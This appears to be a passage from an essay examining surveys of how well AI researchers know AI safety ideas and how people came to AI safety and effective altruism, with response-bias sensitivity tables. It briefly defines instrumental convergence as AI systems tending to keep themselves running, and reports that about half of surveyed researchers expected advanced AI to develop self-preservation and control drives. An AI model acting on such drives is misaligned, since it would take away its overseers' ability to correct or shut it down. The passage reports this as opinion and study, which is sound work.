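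Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Idea | Had never heard of it or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. The study's summary says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% had heard of it, because the other 63% were in the two lowest categories, and one of those was for people who had heard the term but knew nothing more.

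The survey came closest to testing whether people knew Yudkowsky's work when it asked about coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should aim for what a wiser humanity would want. Readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would probably recognise the idea too. Only 8% knew it well or fairly well.

People interested in AI safety were probably more likely to respond. If those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well were three times as likely to respond as the rest, their true share would be 8% instead of 21%, which would strengthen the conclusion that most AI researchers didn't know the idea well.

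But people worried even without knowing the vocabulary. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About half agreed that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of the idea of instrumental convergence. So a researcher could reach one of the main ideas in AI safety without reading the essays or anything else that uses their terms.

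Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so one answer accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. In a small experiment within the survey, participants read either one of three texts on the dangers of technology or, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts clearly changed their opinions. But only 87 people remained at that stage, divided among four texts, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Alexander found in 2016.

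Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates later described an invitation that asked for views on the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety, so as not to attract only people who already cared about it. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied, and thought that those who did were unusually sociable, keen to help or interested in the payment.

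Of these researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. During the interview, Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 people accepted the argument, including 30 who had not heard of AI alignment before. Five or six months later, about half of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

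These figures are rough because Gates didn't ask everyone the same questions, and one person sorted most of the answers without a systematic second check. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, and far more researchers must have heard of alignment since.

The two studies show that many AI researchers knew little about the ideas in Yudkowsky's writing but were open to the arguments. If such a researcher later moved into AI safety, the essays would probably have played no part, and the LessWrong census and the EA Survey would probably not record the move. A researcher who changed direction after talking to Gates would struggle to find a suitable option in the usual list of first contacts.

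Neither study shows how many people have taken this route. Both describe AI researchers, very few of whom had entered AI safety. The published occupation percentages in Field's survey fit a total of 86 people, which would make eight of them safety researchers. Most of these came from the Cambridge fellowship, so even this survey found its entrants mainly through a training programme.

In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, 11% named Yudkowsky's writing as one of the four biggest influences on their careers. If such surveys could not reach a fifth of all entrants, and none of those people would have named him, the true figure would be 9%. If they could not reach half, it would be between 5% and 6%.

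### Which findings hold up

For each result, we can calculate how unequal the response would have to be to produce it if there were no real difference.

| Finding | Reported figures | Difference in response that would erase it |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong's share of first contacts with effective altruism fell from 2014 to 2024 | 34.2% to 6–7% | 7 to 8 times |
| 80,000 Hours' share of first contacts rose from 2014 to 2024 | 5.5% to 15.8% | 3.2 times |
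| 80,000 Hours introduced more people than LessWrong did, in 2024 | 15.8% against 6–7% | 2.3 to 2.6 times |
| More people credited Yudkowsky's writing than MacAskill's, in 2023 | 37 against 17 | 2.2 times |
| Most LessWrong readers had read at least half of the Sequences, in 2023 | 59.4% | 1.5 times |

In the first two rows, the number is how much r would have to change between the two surveys. In the other rows, it is how much more likely one group would have to be than the other to answer.

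The evidence is strongest for LessWrong's decline, although its size is very uncertain. If people from LessWrong were three times as likely as others to answer in 2014, and half as likely in 2024, the true fall would be from about 15% to 12%. That combination is unlikely but not absurd, since LessWrong's link brought in over a third of respondents in 2014 and hardly anyone in later years. The decline also appears within the 2018 survey, where fewer people from LessWrong had joined in each year after 2015. This is better evidence, because a change between surveys in where the organisers posted their links can't explain a pattern within a single survey.

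The rise of 80,000 Hours is probably real too, but the surveys don't show whether its share tripled or grew only somewhat, because the first survey probably undercounted people who came through 80,000 Hours and later ones probably overcounted them. In 2024, 80,000 Hours would still have been ahead of LessWrong, with 11.5% against at most 9%, if everyone who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours' own link were excluded.

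A fairly small bias in the choice of respondents could produce Yudkowsky's lead over MacAskill, but the bias more likely favoured MacAskill. Open Philanthropy found many of its respondents through organisations connected to effective altruism, where people were more likely to have read him than people in AI safety as a whole were.

The figures for how much people had read are the most sensitive to who responds. People who have read hundreds of essays by LessWrong's founder are surely more willing to fill in the site's census than occasional visitors. If people who had read at least half of the Sequences were three times as likely as other readers to take the 2023 census, only a third of LessWrong readers would have read that much. The claim that most had read at least half is safe only for people who took the census.

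The share who came through HPMOR would shrink in the same way, from 25.6% in 2014 to about 10%, which would still be a lot for one novel.
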